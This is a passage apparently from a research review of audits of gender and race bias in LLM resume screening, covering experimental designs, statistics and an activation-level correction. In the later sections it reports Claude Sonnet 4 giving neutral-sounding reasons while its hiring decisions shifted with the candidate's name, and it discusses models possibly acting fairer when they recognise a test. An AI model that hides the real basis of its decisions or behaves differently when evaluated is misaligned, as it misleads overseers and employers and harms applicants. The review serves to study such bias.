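The audit covered 70 professions with 10 job descriptions each. With 22 models and two showings, the total was 30,800 decisions, of which about 0.4% were unusable, for instance because the model refused to choose. Rozado drew the names at random from lists of 110 male first names, 110 female first names and 110 surnames. Long lists help because a model can favor a particular name for no obvious demographic reason. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found in *Fragile preferences* that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials, although they had picked both as ordinary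 white American names.

### Differences between models and occupations

The 22 models ranged from large commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to small open ones, such as Gemma 2 9B. The preference for women was statistically significant in each of them. With about 1,400 decisions per model, a model had to choose the woman roughly 52% of the time to pass Rozado's significance test, so even the least lopsided model favored women by nearly 4 percentage points. Neither larger models nor reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were reliably more balanced than the others.

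Women also came out ahead in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant. The advantage tended to be larger in occupations with a higher share of women (a correlation of 0.48), and that share accounts for just under a quarter of the variation in its size. Occupational stereotypes may have affected how large the advantage was, but they did not reverse it even in male-dominated jobs.

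### What the other experiments isolate

Rozado ran five variations on the main experiment:

| What the models saw | What this isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A man's name and a woman's name | The effect of names alone | 56.9% of choices went to women |
| Names plus a line stating each candidate's gender | Whether a clearer signal strengthens the effect | 58.9% went to women |
| "Candidate A" for the man and "Candidate B" for the woman | The effect of the labels | 52.3% went to Candidate A |
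| The same labels, alternating between men and women | Whether a gap remains when gender is hidden | Even split between men and women |
| One resume at a time, scored from 1 to 10 | Whether the gap depends on comparing candidates | Average of 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men |
| Pronouns after one of the two names | The effect of listing pronouns | 53.0% went to the candidate with pronouns |

The two experiments with neutral labels show how easily an audit can produce a false result. Twelve models significantly favored Candidate A and two favored Candidate B. In the first experiment, A always stood for the man, so an auditor who stopped there might have reported a 4.6-point advantage for men, even though the models had no information about gender. Alternating the labels removed the gap, as it should if the procedure works. Rozado describes the experiment as a sanity check.

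Listing pronouns helped both men ("he/him") and women ("she/her"), with a significant effect in 17 of the 22 models, though women still did better overall.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. In the main experiment, the first candidate won 63.5% of the time. This preference was significant in 21 models, while the remaining one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, tended to pick the second candidate. Since women came first in half of the showings, the two overall percentages are enough to work out the rates for each order:

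- A woman listed first won about 70% of the time.
- A woman listed second won about 43% of the time.

A man listed first was therefore usually chosen over a woman with equivalent qualifications. An employer who always listed men first could select mostly men, even though the models as a group favor women.

The scoring experiment found almost no gap between women's and men's average scores, which come from Rozado's 2025 preprint of the same title. The difference of 0.04 points was significant when Rozado pooled all the models, but not in any single model. The experiment isn't perfectly comparable with the main one, because it changed the question somewhat as well as the format. The scoring instructions included no job description and asked instead about the candidate's "overall suitability for a professional role".

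### How near-ties magnify a small preference

A gap of 0.04 on a 10-point scale equals about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 0.45-point advantage for women that An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's scores. Though small, it could explain a 13.8-point gap in choices if many candidates are nearly tied.

Suppose that a female name adds 0.04 to a resume's score, and that the model always picks the higher score. Consider two pairs of resumes:

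| | Scores without names | First showing (A is the man's) | Second showing (A is the woman's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | A 8.70, B 8.40 | 8.70 against 8.44, so the man wins | 8.74 against 8.40, so the woman wins |
| Near-tie | A 8.70, B 8.68 | 8.70 against 8.72, so the woman wins | 8.74 against 8.68, so the woman wins |

The name changes the winner only when the resumes are less than 0.04 points apart. If 14 of every 100 pairs are that close, and each pair is judged twice with the names swapped, women win all 28 choices between near-tied resumes and 86 of the other 172. That makes 114 out of 200, or 57%, almost exactly Rozado's result. With the same average gap of 0.04 between women's and men's scores, women would win every time if every pair were a near-tie, and 50.5% of the time if only one in 100 were.

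The gap in choices therefore depends on both how strongly the model favors one group and how evenly matched the candidates are. For the same reason, Rozado's 13.8-point gap isn't directly comparable to the callback gaps from field experiments, where employers could contact both applicants or neither.

The example shows that the two results are compatible, but not that models choose this way. Direct comparison may also change how a model evaluates the candidates. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of written answers, including some designed so that the worse answer looked better. On these misleading pairs, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judges 78% of the time when it scored each answer separately, but only 68% when it compared them directly. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison worked better. If a name acts like other superficial features, comparing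 resumes side by side could give the name more influence.

Forced choices can also hide a preference. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that values one option at 5 and another at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. The option listed first always wins, so testing both orders gives an even split even though the model prefers the option it values at 5.1. Adding randomness to the answers makes the preference visible. In the researchers' resume tests, GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in the position it favored 92.8% of the time. Nearly all the candidates who won from the less favorable position were women.

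If near-ties drive the result, the advantage for women should shrink when one candidate is clearly stronger. Rozado did not test this. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of resumes in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of these pairs, and models generally made more mistakes when the resumes were more alike. When the qualifications were equal, the models could decline to choose but did not do so reliably. In some occupations, including software engineering, some models favored Black and female candidates.

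### Resumes written by language models

Rozado used language models to write both the resumes and the job descriptions, which made it easy to cover 70 professions and keep signs of gender out of the text. Real resumes vary more in style and quality, and men and women may describe similar work differently.

The artificial resumes probably also made the gap larger. Thirteen models wrote them from similar instructions, so candidates for the same job were closely matched and near-ties were likely common. Rozado acknowledges this but argues that it resembles the last stage of hiring, when an employer chooses among a few similar finalists. The results are less informative about a first screening, where many applicants are clearly unsuitable.

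The resumes were also less varied than the number of decisions suggests. Each pair came from a set of only 10 resumes per profession, according to Rozado's blog post *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). The audit didn't vary race, and its results don't show whether the preference for women comes from the original training text or from post-training.

### A forced choice that mostly favored men

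Most models in another forced-choice study favored men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six small open models 332,044 real job ads from an Indian government website. For each ad, the model had to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" for an interview and was told only that the two were equally qualified. Women's share of the recommendations ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. The models tended to recommend men for construction jobs and women for personal care.

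The choice of models can't fully explain the conflict with Rozado's results. Llama 3.1 8B recommended women only 41% of the time in this audit, while the version Rozado tested favored them. The two audits differed in several other ways, including the country and the use of titles instead of names. The lack of resumes in this audit is a plausible cause, since the models had little to rely on except stereotypes about who does each job.

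### Chosen more often but offered less

An earlier study, *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024), found that a model can favor women in one hiring decision and men in another. It asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3-70B to pick one of eight candidates, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The only information about the candidates was their first names and a statement that they had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

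Nghiem and colleagues then gave the models one candidate at a time, with a short biography, and asked what salary to offer. In almost every occupation where the offers differed significantly by gender, the models offered women less. The differences were small, at most 1.8% for the same biography. The gap in actual US earnings averaged about 13% in the occupations for which the researchers had data.

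The results for race also depended on whether GPT-3.5 was choosing a candidate or suggesting a salary. Black men were its most frequent choice in only one of the 40 occupations. But when it suggested salaries for 28 occupations, it suggested significantly more for Black men than for white men in 16 and less in one. It suggested less for white women than for white men in 19 occupations and more in none.

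The two tasks differed in format and in how much information they gave the models about the candidates, and either difference could have contributed to the reversal. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that choosing one of several candidates increases preferential treatment. But the conflict between hiring and pay also appeared without side-by-side comparison. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) showed seven older models one resume at a time and asked separately whether to hire the candidate and how much to pay. Overall, women were 14% more likely to get the job. All the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average, although the overall gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar.

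### Promotions, loans and layoffs

Rozado later extended the choice experiments beyond resumes in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The report recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from AI systems that choose between people, while monitoring the outcomes for each group. The publisher's standpoint is relevant to how the report frames the debate over fairness, but Rozado released the prompts and the models' answers, so other researchers can check the experiments.

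The experiments covered 20 models and 24 kinds of decision, again with documents written by language models and names swapped between showings. In half of them, such as promotions, university admissions and mortgages, being chosen was a benefit. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of these cases when the documents stated each person's gender, and in 54.1% when only the name indicated it. Both figures are 2 to 3 percentage points lower than in the equivalent hiring experiments.

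In the other half, being chosen meant a loss, such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. In these scenarios, the models chose women 48.7% of the time. The only scenario with a significant gender gap was a dispute between partners, in which the models chose the man as the one at fault more often.

Men made up 51.3% of the people chosen for bad outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, so the models don't just tend to name the woman whatever the question. But if they protected women from harm as strongly as they favored them for good outcomes, the share of men would have been about 56%.

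Rozado also tested ethnicity, using names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans and a line stating the person's ethnicity. Most models showed no significant difference in the favorable scenarios. Across all the models, white candidates won slightly less often, but this gap disappeared when names were the only signal of ethnicity. Because Rozado varied gender and ethnicity in separate experiments, the results can't show whether Black men and Black women fared differently.

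## Adding company details and a strict hiring bar favored Black and female candidates

Most audits give the model little more than a resume and a short request. A real employer would also describe the company and how selective it is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that adding such details could turn a gap near zero into a large one. When the prompt included Meta's name, office locations and text about its culture, all seven models tested favored Black candidates over white candidates with the same resume, by 2 to 12 percentage points. They also favored women, usually by less. These gaps appeared even though every prompt included an instruction against bias.

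### An instruction that worked in simple scenarios

The experiment builds on an earlier Anthropic paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used a language model to write 70 short scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no decision about one person, such as whether to grant a visa, approve a loan or make a job offer. Yes was always the better outcome for the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender, and recorded how likely Claude 2.0 was to answer yes.

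They measured the gaps in log-odds:

score = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the probability of a yes for one group, and q is the probability of a yes for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 means that p is 73% if q is 50%, but only 98% if q is 95%, because p cannot exceed 100%.

Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and was less favorable to people over 60. When only a name indicated race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

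Tamkin and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts. Two of the most effective were a statement that discrimination was illegal and a request to ignore the demographic details. With these, the average score across seven traits fell to about 0.15, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54%. The instructions changed little else, since the model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones.

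### Real resumes and a named employer

Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions would still work in a more realistic setting. They took up to 120 real resumes from IT workers and changed the name, pronouns and email address to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The model then decided whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt included one of four instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
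- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues' study against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups
- advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary job requirements that might exclude protected groups
- a long statement on equal opportunity, which rejects favoring candidates by race in either direction

The plain version contained little else. The realistic versions added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also set a strict hiring bar, with more than 200 applicants for 10 interviews and an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

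### Gaps by model and context

The table shows which group each model favored and by how many percentage points, averaged over the four instructions:

| Model | Race, plain | Race, Meta details | Gender, plain | Gender, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Black by 1.9 | Black by 11.6 | Men by 0.3 | Women by 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | White by 0.7 | Black by 10.3 | Women by 0.9 | Women by 2.6 |
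| Claude Sonnet 4 | Black by 1.1 | Black by 8.9 | Women by 1.1 | Women by 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black by 0.5 | Black by 8.4 | Women by 0.7 | Women by 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | Black by 1.1 | Black by 6.6 | Women by 3.8 | Women by 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black by 0.5 | Black by 3.8 | Women by 0.2 | Women by 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Black by 0.5 | Black by 2.1 | Women by 0.2 | Women by 0.3 |

The largest race gap is more than five times the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers, and it is in the opposite direction. GPT-4o is a partial exception to the pattern because it favored women by nearly 4 points even in the plain version.

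No instruction was reliably the best. With the Meta details, GPT-4o's race gap was 1.3 points after the legal reminder and 9.6 points after the advice about hidden assumptions. For Mistral, the warning from the earlier study left a gap of 4.1 points, while the other three left gaps of 13 to 15 points. Averaged across the seven models, the race gap was largest, at 8.4 points, with the statement that explicitly rejected favoring either race.

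The models favored the same groups when the prompts used other companies. With General Motors' culture text and the strict hiring bar, the four open models (Mistral and the three Gemmas) favored Black candidates by 2.5 to 5.7 points and women by 1.6 to 3.5. The three commercial models also favored both groups when the employer was Palantir, hiring in Texas.

The hiring bar had its clearest effect when the models had to give a short explanation before answering. With the Meta details alone, the race gap was close to zero for Gemini and 2.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test. GPT-4o still favored Black candidates under all four instructions, by nearly 4 points on average, although Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as eliminated. Adding the strict bar raised the gaps to 7.4 points for Gemini, 7.8 for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-4o. Under one instruction,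 GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white candidates for interviews.

Small gaps under a single instruction could easily be due to chance. Most of these tests compared 222 pairs, so a gap had to be at least six pairs, or 2.7 points, to reach significance on McNemar's test, even if every pair with different outcomes favored the same group. Averaging over four instructions helps, but all four were tested on the same resumes. The published margins of error treat the results as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

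Karvonen and Marks report race and gender separately, so their results don't show whether Black men benefited as much as Black women. Black men could have done worse than white men in Mistral's decisions only if the race gap were more than 23 points larger among women than among men, which seems unlikely. For Gemma 2, a difference of just over 4 points would be enough.

The published results also don't include a test with the same company details but no instruction, so they don't show whether the instructions reduced the gaps or contributed to them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota et al., 2026) made this comparison, but only for gender. Five models scored 60 resumes in a Japanese format for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. On a 10-point scale, women scored 0.162 points higher than men without an instruction, and 0.137 points higher when the prompt told the models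 to disregard names and gender. The instruction therefore didn't cause the gap in this test, and the small reduction was not significant.

### A college in place of a name

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether models respond to a less direct signal of race. They removed the names and added one line to each resume, listing the candidate as a member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or a mostly white college in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). With the Meta details, the four open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points.

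Hiding names would therefore not have prevented the gap. But the colleges may also differ in prestige or academic focus, so this test alone can't establish that the models were responding to race.

Models don't always favor the same groups when resumes signal demographics less directly. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on Singapore-style resumes without names, in which languages, hobbies and activities hinted at ethnicity and gender. Resumes that suggested Chinese or white men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women. This comparison mixes ethnicity with gender, but it shows that the advantage for women and minorities in the US-style tests is not universal.

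### Neutral reasons for different decisions

Despite the gaps, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the short explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They searched the explanations for relevant keywords and also had GPT-4o review them.

They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before answering, in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 resumes, but its reasoning never acknowledged demographics as a factor. One of these resumes described about 20 years of mostly military IT experience. The model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the skills were transferable. It rejected the same resume under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format, a military background and a lack of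 experience at modern tech companies. It had noted similar weaknesses for Williams but given them less weight, and either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reached similar conclusions using the same resume dataset and an automated search for hidden influences. A language model proposed features that might affect decisions and wrote versions of each resume with and without them. The researchers counted an influence as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect and the tested model rarely cited it as a reason when the decision changed. Five of the seven models had hidden gaps favoring women, and five had hidden gaps favoring Black-sounding names. None had hidden gaps favoring men or white candidates.

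These gaps were about 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the models reasoned before answering, which had also reduced the gaps in the original experiment. The search excluded influences that the model cited, so a model without a hidden gap may still have a gap based on an influence it mentioned. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature unusually often, in 67.5% of its initial answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

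The study is a useful replication with a different method, but it reused the original resumes, and Karvonen and Marks had already tested four of its seven models. It also doesn't show that newer models behave the same way. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) found no significant race or gender effects when GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol scored resumes against a fixed rubric.

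### Correcting the gap inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how the models process race and gender. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. If Black and white names consistently produce different activations, the difference between them defines a direction that separates the two groups. The correction finds this direction and removes the difference along it:

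1. Run the model on Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, and average the activations separately for Black and white people at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scale the list to a length of 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Find the position of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model screens a resume, move every activation v to that midpoint:

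new v = v − (v·u − b)u

The position v·u is calculated the same way as the similarity score for embeddings. Suppose the white average is at 3 and the Black average is at 1, so the midpoint is 2. If u is (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (4, 2) is at position 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. That is 2 above the midpoint, so the correction subtracts 2 × u, which gives (2.8, 0.4), at position 2. Information at right angles to u stays the same. Karvonen and Marks applied the correction for both race and gender to every word at every layer. This requires access to a model's internals, so they tested it only on the four open models.

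With the Meta details, the race gaps ranged from 2.1 to 11.6 points before the correction and were 0.6 points or less after it. Averaged over the instructions, every race and gender gap was below 2.5 points, but some gaps under a single instruction were larger. For example, Gemma 3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points under one instruction. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

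These results are good evidence that the gaps depend on the models' internal representations of race and gender. The correction used directions found in unrelated scenarios that didn't signal race through colleges, yet it also reduced the gaps in the college test to about 2 points or less. The models therefore probably treated the colleges partly as a sign of race.

The correction may also have changed more than the influence of race and gender. For Mistral, it closed the race gap by lowering the acceptance rate for Black candidates from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for white candidates barely changed. But Gemma 3 12B had accepted 48.3% of white candidates and 58.6% of Black candidates, and after the correction it accepted about 67% of both. Removing only the influence of race shouldn't raise both groups' acceptance rates well above the higher of the two original rates. Moving activations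 by similar amounts along arbitrary directions would help show how specific the effect is, but Karvonen and Marks don't report such a test.

The correction also doesn't explain why the models favored these groups. A race direction separates groups without indicating which one a model prefers. Tamkin and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the preferences they found in Claude 2.0. The people who rated answers during post-training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or the model may have overgeneralized from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Neither study tested these explanations.

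### Why context might bring the gap out

The added details may have had this effect partly because they made the models stricter. The Meta text reduced Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%, and Gemma 3 12B's from 86% to 54%. The other two open models, which had much smaller race gaps, still accepted about 80% of candidates. If a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for a name to change the decision, so a preference can go unnoticed.

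Stricter standards seem to explain only part of the difference. Mistral's race gap with the Meta details corresponds to a log-odds difference of about 0.49. At the plain version's acceptance rate, that would produce a gap of about 5.5 points, but the actual gap was 1.9. For Gemma 3 12B, the same rough calculation gives an expected gap of about 5 points in favor of Black candidates, but the model slightly favored white ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about four in five candidates both in the plain version with the legal reminder and in the Meta version with the advice about hidden assumptions, but its race gap was 0.5 points in the first and 7.5 in the second.

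Another possibility is that the models were responding to language about diversity. Karvonen and Marks removed the section of Meta's text on the value of varied backgrounds, but the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same. The remaining text still included phrases such as "Serve everyone", and the company's name alone might signal a preference for diversity to a model.

Wording did make a large difference in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). Six small open models rated how well jobs suited candidates whose race was stated in the prompt. When the job ads used inclusive language, Black candidates averaged 8.45 out of 10 and white candidates 7.16. When the ads used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", the averages were 6.25 and 6.16, so the gap almost disappeared. But the models were rating whether the job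 suited the candidate, not whether the candidate was good enough for the job. An ad that welcomes underrepresented applicants might reasonably get a higher rating for a Black candidate.

A third possibility is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. A short prompt with a resume and a warning about bias resembles a published fairness test, while a page of company text looks more like real use. A model that recognized the short prompt as a test might take more care to treat the groups equally. Karvonen and Marks mention that evaluation awareness generally makes it hard to judge whether a model is unbiased, but they didn't test it here. The realistic prompts also contained the warnings about bias, so a model might have recognized those prompts as tests too.

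## How the direction changed across fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Most audits tested different models in different ways, so comparing them can't show whether models have changed over time. Gao and colleagues gave the same task to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. None of the thirteen later models significantly favored white names or men, and most favored Black names, women or both. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations. The results for the later models are solid, but the evidence that earlier models favored white names and men comes from GPT-3.5 alone.

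### One question for every model

Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 real postings for entry-level US jobs, chosen to match the mix of large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. For each posting, they built four pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same schools, past jobs, age and gender, and differed only in name. Excluding one posting with missing details left 6,006 × 4 = 24,024 pairs. For the gender test, they compared a man and a woman of the same race, once with Black names and once with white names, which doubled the total to 48,048 pairs.

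The model received one profile at a time, along with the company's name, the job title, the location and the date of the posting. It had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. They also switched off the reasoning that OpenAI's newer models can do before answering.

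The prompt was much less detailed than the one with which Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points. It named a real employer but did not describe the job, the company culture or the hiring bar.

In the table, "n.s." marks gaps that are not statistically significant, and "weak" marks gaps that lose their significance after a correction for testing many models. The share advanced comes from the race test.

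| Model | Year | Share advanced | Race gap favors | Gender gap favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | White by 2.12 | Men by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | Black by 0.35 (n.s.) | Women by 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | Black by 0.61 | Women by 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | Black by 3.01 | Women by 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | Black by 0.16 (n.s.) | Women by 0.53 |
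| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | Black by 0.37 (weak) | Women by 0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | Black by 0.16 (n.s.) | Women by 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | Black by 1.04 | Women by 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | Black by 0.70 | Women by 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | Black by 0.40 (weak) | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | Black by 1.04 | Women by 0.63 |
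| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | Black by 0.14 (n.s.) | Men by 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | Black by 0.67 | Women by 0.18 (weak) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | Black by 1.60 | Women by 0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025. Their figures for GPT-oss-120b also look unreliable. The model advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same kind of profiles. No other model's rate differed by more than 9 points between the two tests.

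### GPT-3.5's race gap by hand

GPT-3.5 gave both copies of a resume the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, the discordant pairs, only the white name got a yes 953 times and only the Black name 443 times. The difference is 510 pairs:

callback gap = 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 points in favor of white names

McNemar's test uses the same two counts:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

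That is far above the 3.84 needed for significance, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test treats all pairs as independent, but each posting supplied four of them, so Gao and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. Their conclusions stayed the same.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much closer case, with discordant pairs splitting 1,016 to 926 in favor of Black names. The test statistic is 89² / 1,942 ≈ 4.1, which passes the usual 5% threshold. But even if none of the fourteen models had a race gap, fourteen independent tests would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for the statistic to about 8.5. Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast (5.3) both fall short. Seven of the thirteen later models still significantly favor Black names after the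 correction, and nine of the twelve with gender results favor women.

GPT-3.5 favored white names more strongly than its gap in points suggests, because it advanced 91% of candidates overall. That rate implies that it rejected about 7.9% of white names and 10.1% of Black names, so it rejected Black names roughly a quarter more often. Llama-3.1-8B has a larger gap in points, but it advanced only 42% of candidates. In log-odds, which account for the overall rate, GPT-3.5's preference for white names (0.26) was about twice as strong as Llama's preference for Black names (0.12).

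GPT-5.4-mini has almost no race gap, but it still made different decisions for the two copies in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5 did. These pairs split almost evenly between favoring one race and favoring the other. Some of the differences may be noise, since commercial models can vary slightly even at a temperature of zero. Running each profile twice under the same name would have shown how many.

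### How much of the reversal rests on GPT-3.5

The finding about later models is well supported within this setup. All thirteen race estimates favor Black names, and the models come from eight developers. Even the least certain estimate, for GPT-oss-120b, is consistent with a gap of at most 0.27 points in favor of white names.

The evidence for the starting point of the supposed reversal is much weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model representing 2023. Even the version tested may not be from that year, since OpenAI updated the model several times, most recently in January 2024, and Gao and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

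Other evidence on models from that period is mixed. Claude 2.0, released in July 2023, already favored women and non-white people in Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, though its advantage for Black people was not significant when only a name signaled race. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024), the first version of Gaebler and colleagues' teaching audit, appeared in April 2024, so all its models predate the middle of that year. On average, they slightly favored women. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues that detected no race or gender bias in a handful of models, but they discount it because its resumes differed in more than the name, which makes a small effect harder to find.

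The direction of GPT-3.5's bias isn't stable either. It favored men in this audit, but it scored women higher than men when An and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 100, and it favored both women and minority applicants in the teaching audit. Differences in model version and task could each explain some of this. If the task can change the direction for a single model, the contrast between GPT-3.5 and its successors may also be specific to this prompt. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the wording of a job ad could determine whether open models favored or penalized non-white candidates, which differences between model generations alone would not explain.

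The choice of later models matters too. Eight of the fourteen are small or low-cost versions, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and none is a flagship model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sold at the time. Results can also vary a lot within a generation. Meta released the two Llama models within months of each other, but the small one favored Black names by 3.01 points and the large one by a statistically insignificant 0.16.

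Larger models also favor Black and female candidates in at least one other test. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between two resumes for jobs in 177 occupations. Every model favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. These preferences amount to choosing the woman about 53% of the time and the Black candidate about 52% of the time when the two candidates are equally qualified. But the resumes stated race and gender outright, so the results don't show how the models would respond to names.

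Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and suggest that a single training mechanism may have caused both. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.31 for the thirteen models with both results, but −0.07 without GPT-3.5. Among the later models, the two gaps seem to vary independently. Claude 3 Haiku, which favored women most, had no significant race gap, and Llama-3.1-8B, which favored Black names most, had an unremarkable gender gap.

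### Did post-training overshoot and then settle down?

Gao and colleagues hypothesize that post-training caused the changes, which they say is consistent with their results. They suggest that models first learn a preference for white names from their training text, and that early post-training left it in place. In their view, developers then overcorrected, so that models favored minority names, and more recent methods have brought models closer to neutrality.

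Their clearest example is OpenAI. GPT-3.5 favored white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant race or gender gap. Some other recent results also show no significant gaps. In Ul Haq and colleagues' rubric-based test, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no significant race or gender effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), in its review of earlier audits, reports that Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing.

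The full panel supports a move toward neutrality on gender but not on race:

| Release year | Average race gap | Average gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Black by 1.0 | Women by 2.3 |
| 2025 | Black by 0.5 | Women by 0.8 |
| 2026 | Black by 0.9 | Women by 0.3 |

The newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. Most of the 2024 race average comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Without that model, the average would be 0.4, less than half the 2026 figure. The decline in the gender gap is more convincing because it remains without Claude 3 Haiku, the most extreme case. Still, each year covers only four or five models, and the mix of developers changes. In Anthropic's two small models, too, the advantage for women fell from 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku to 0.41 in Claude Haiku 4.5, while the advantage for Black names rose from 0.35 to 0.70.

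### Comparing models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing ten open base models, which have learned only from text, with their post-trained versions. They report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%.

These percentages are large partly because the starting points were tiny. When the results are converted into choices between equally qualified candidates, the Black candidate's share rose from about 50.5% in the base models to 52.4% after post-training, and the woman's from about 50.6% to 53.2%. The base models already leaned slightly toward Black and female candidates. At least for these models and for explicitly stated race, that contradicts the idea that post-training had to overcome a preference for white candidates learned from text.

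Base models gave almost no weight to qualifications when choosing candidates. Post-training multiplied the weights on education, experience and skills by 3.4 to 4.5, and the weights on race and gender by about 5. The influence of demographics relative to qualifications therefore grew by only about 10% to 50%. Much of the increase in the weights on race and gender could come from models learning to do the task, rather than from a specific push toward minority candidates.

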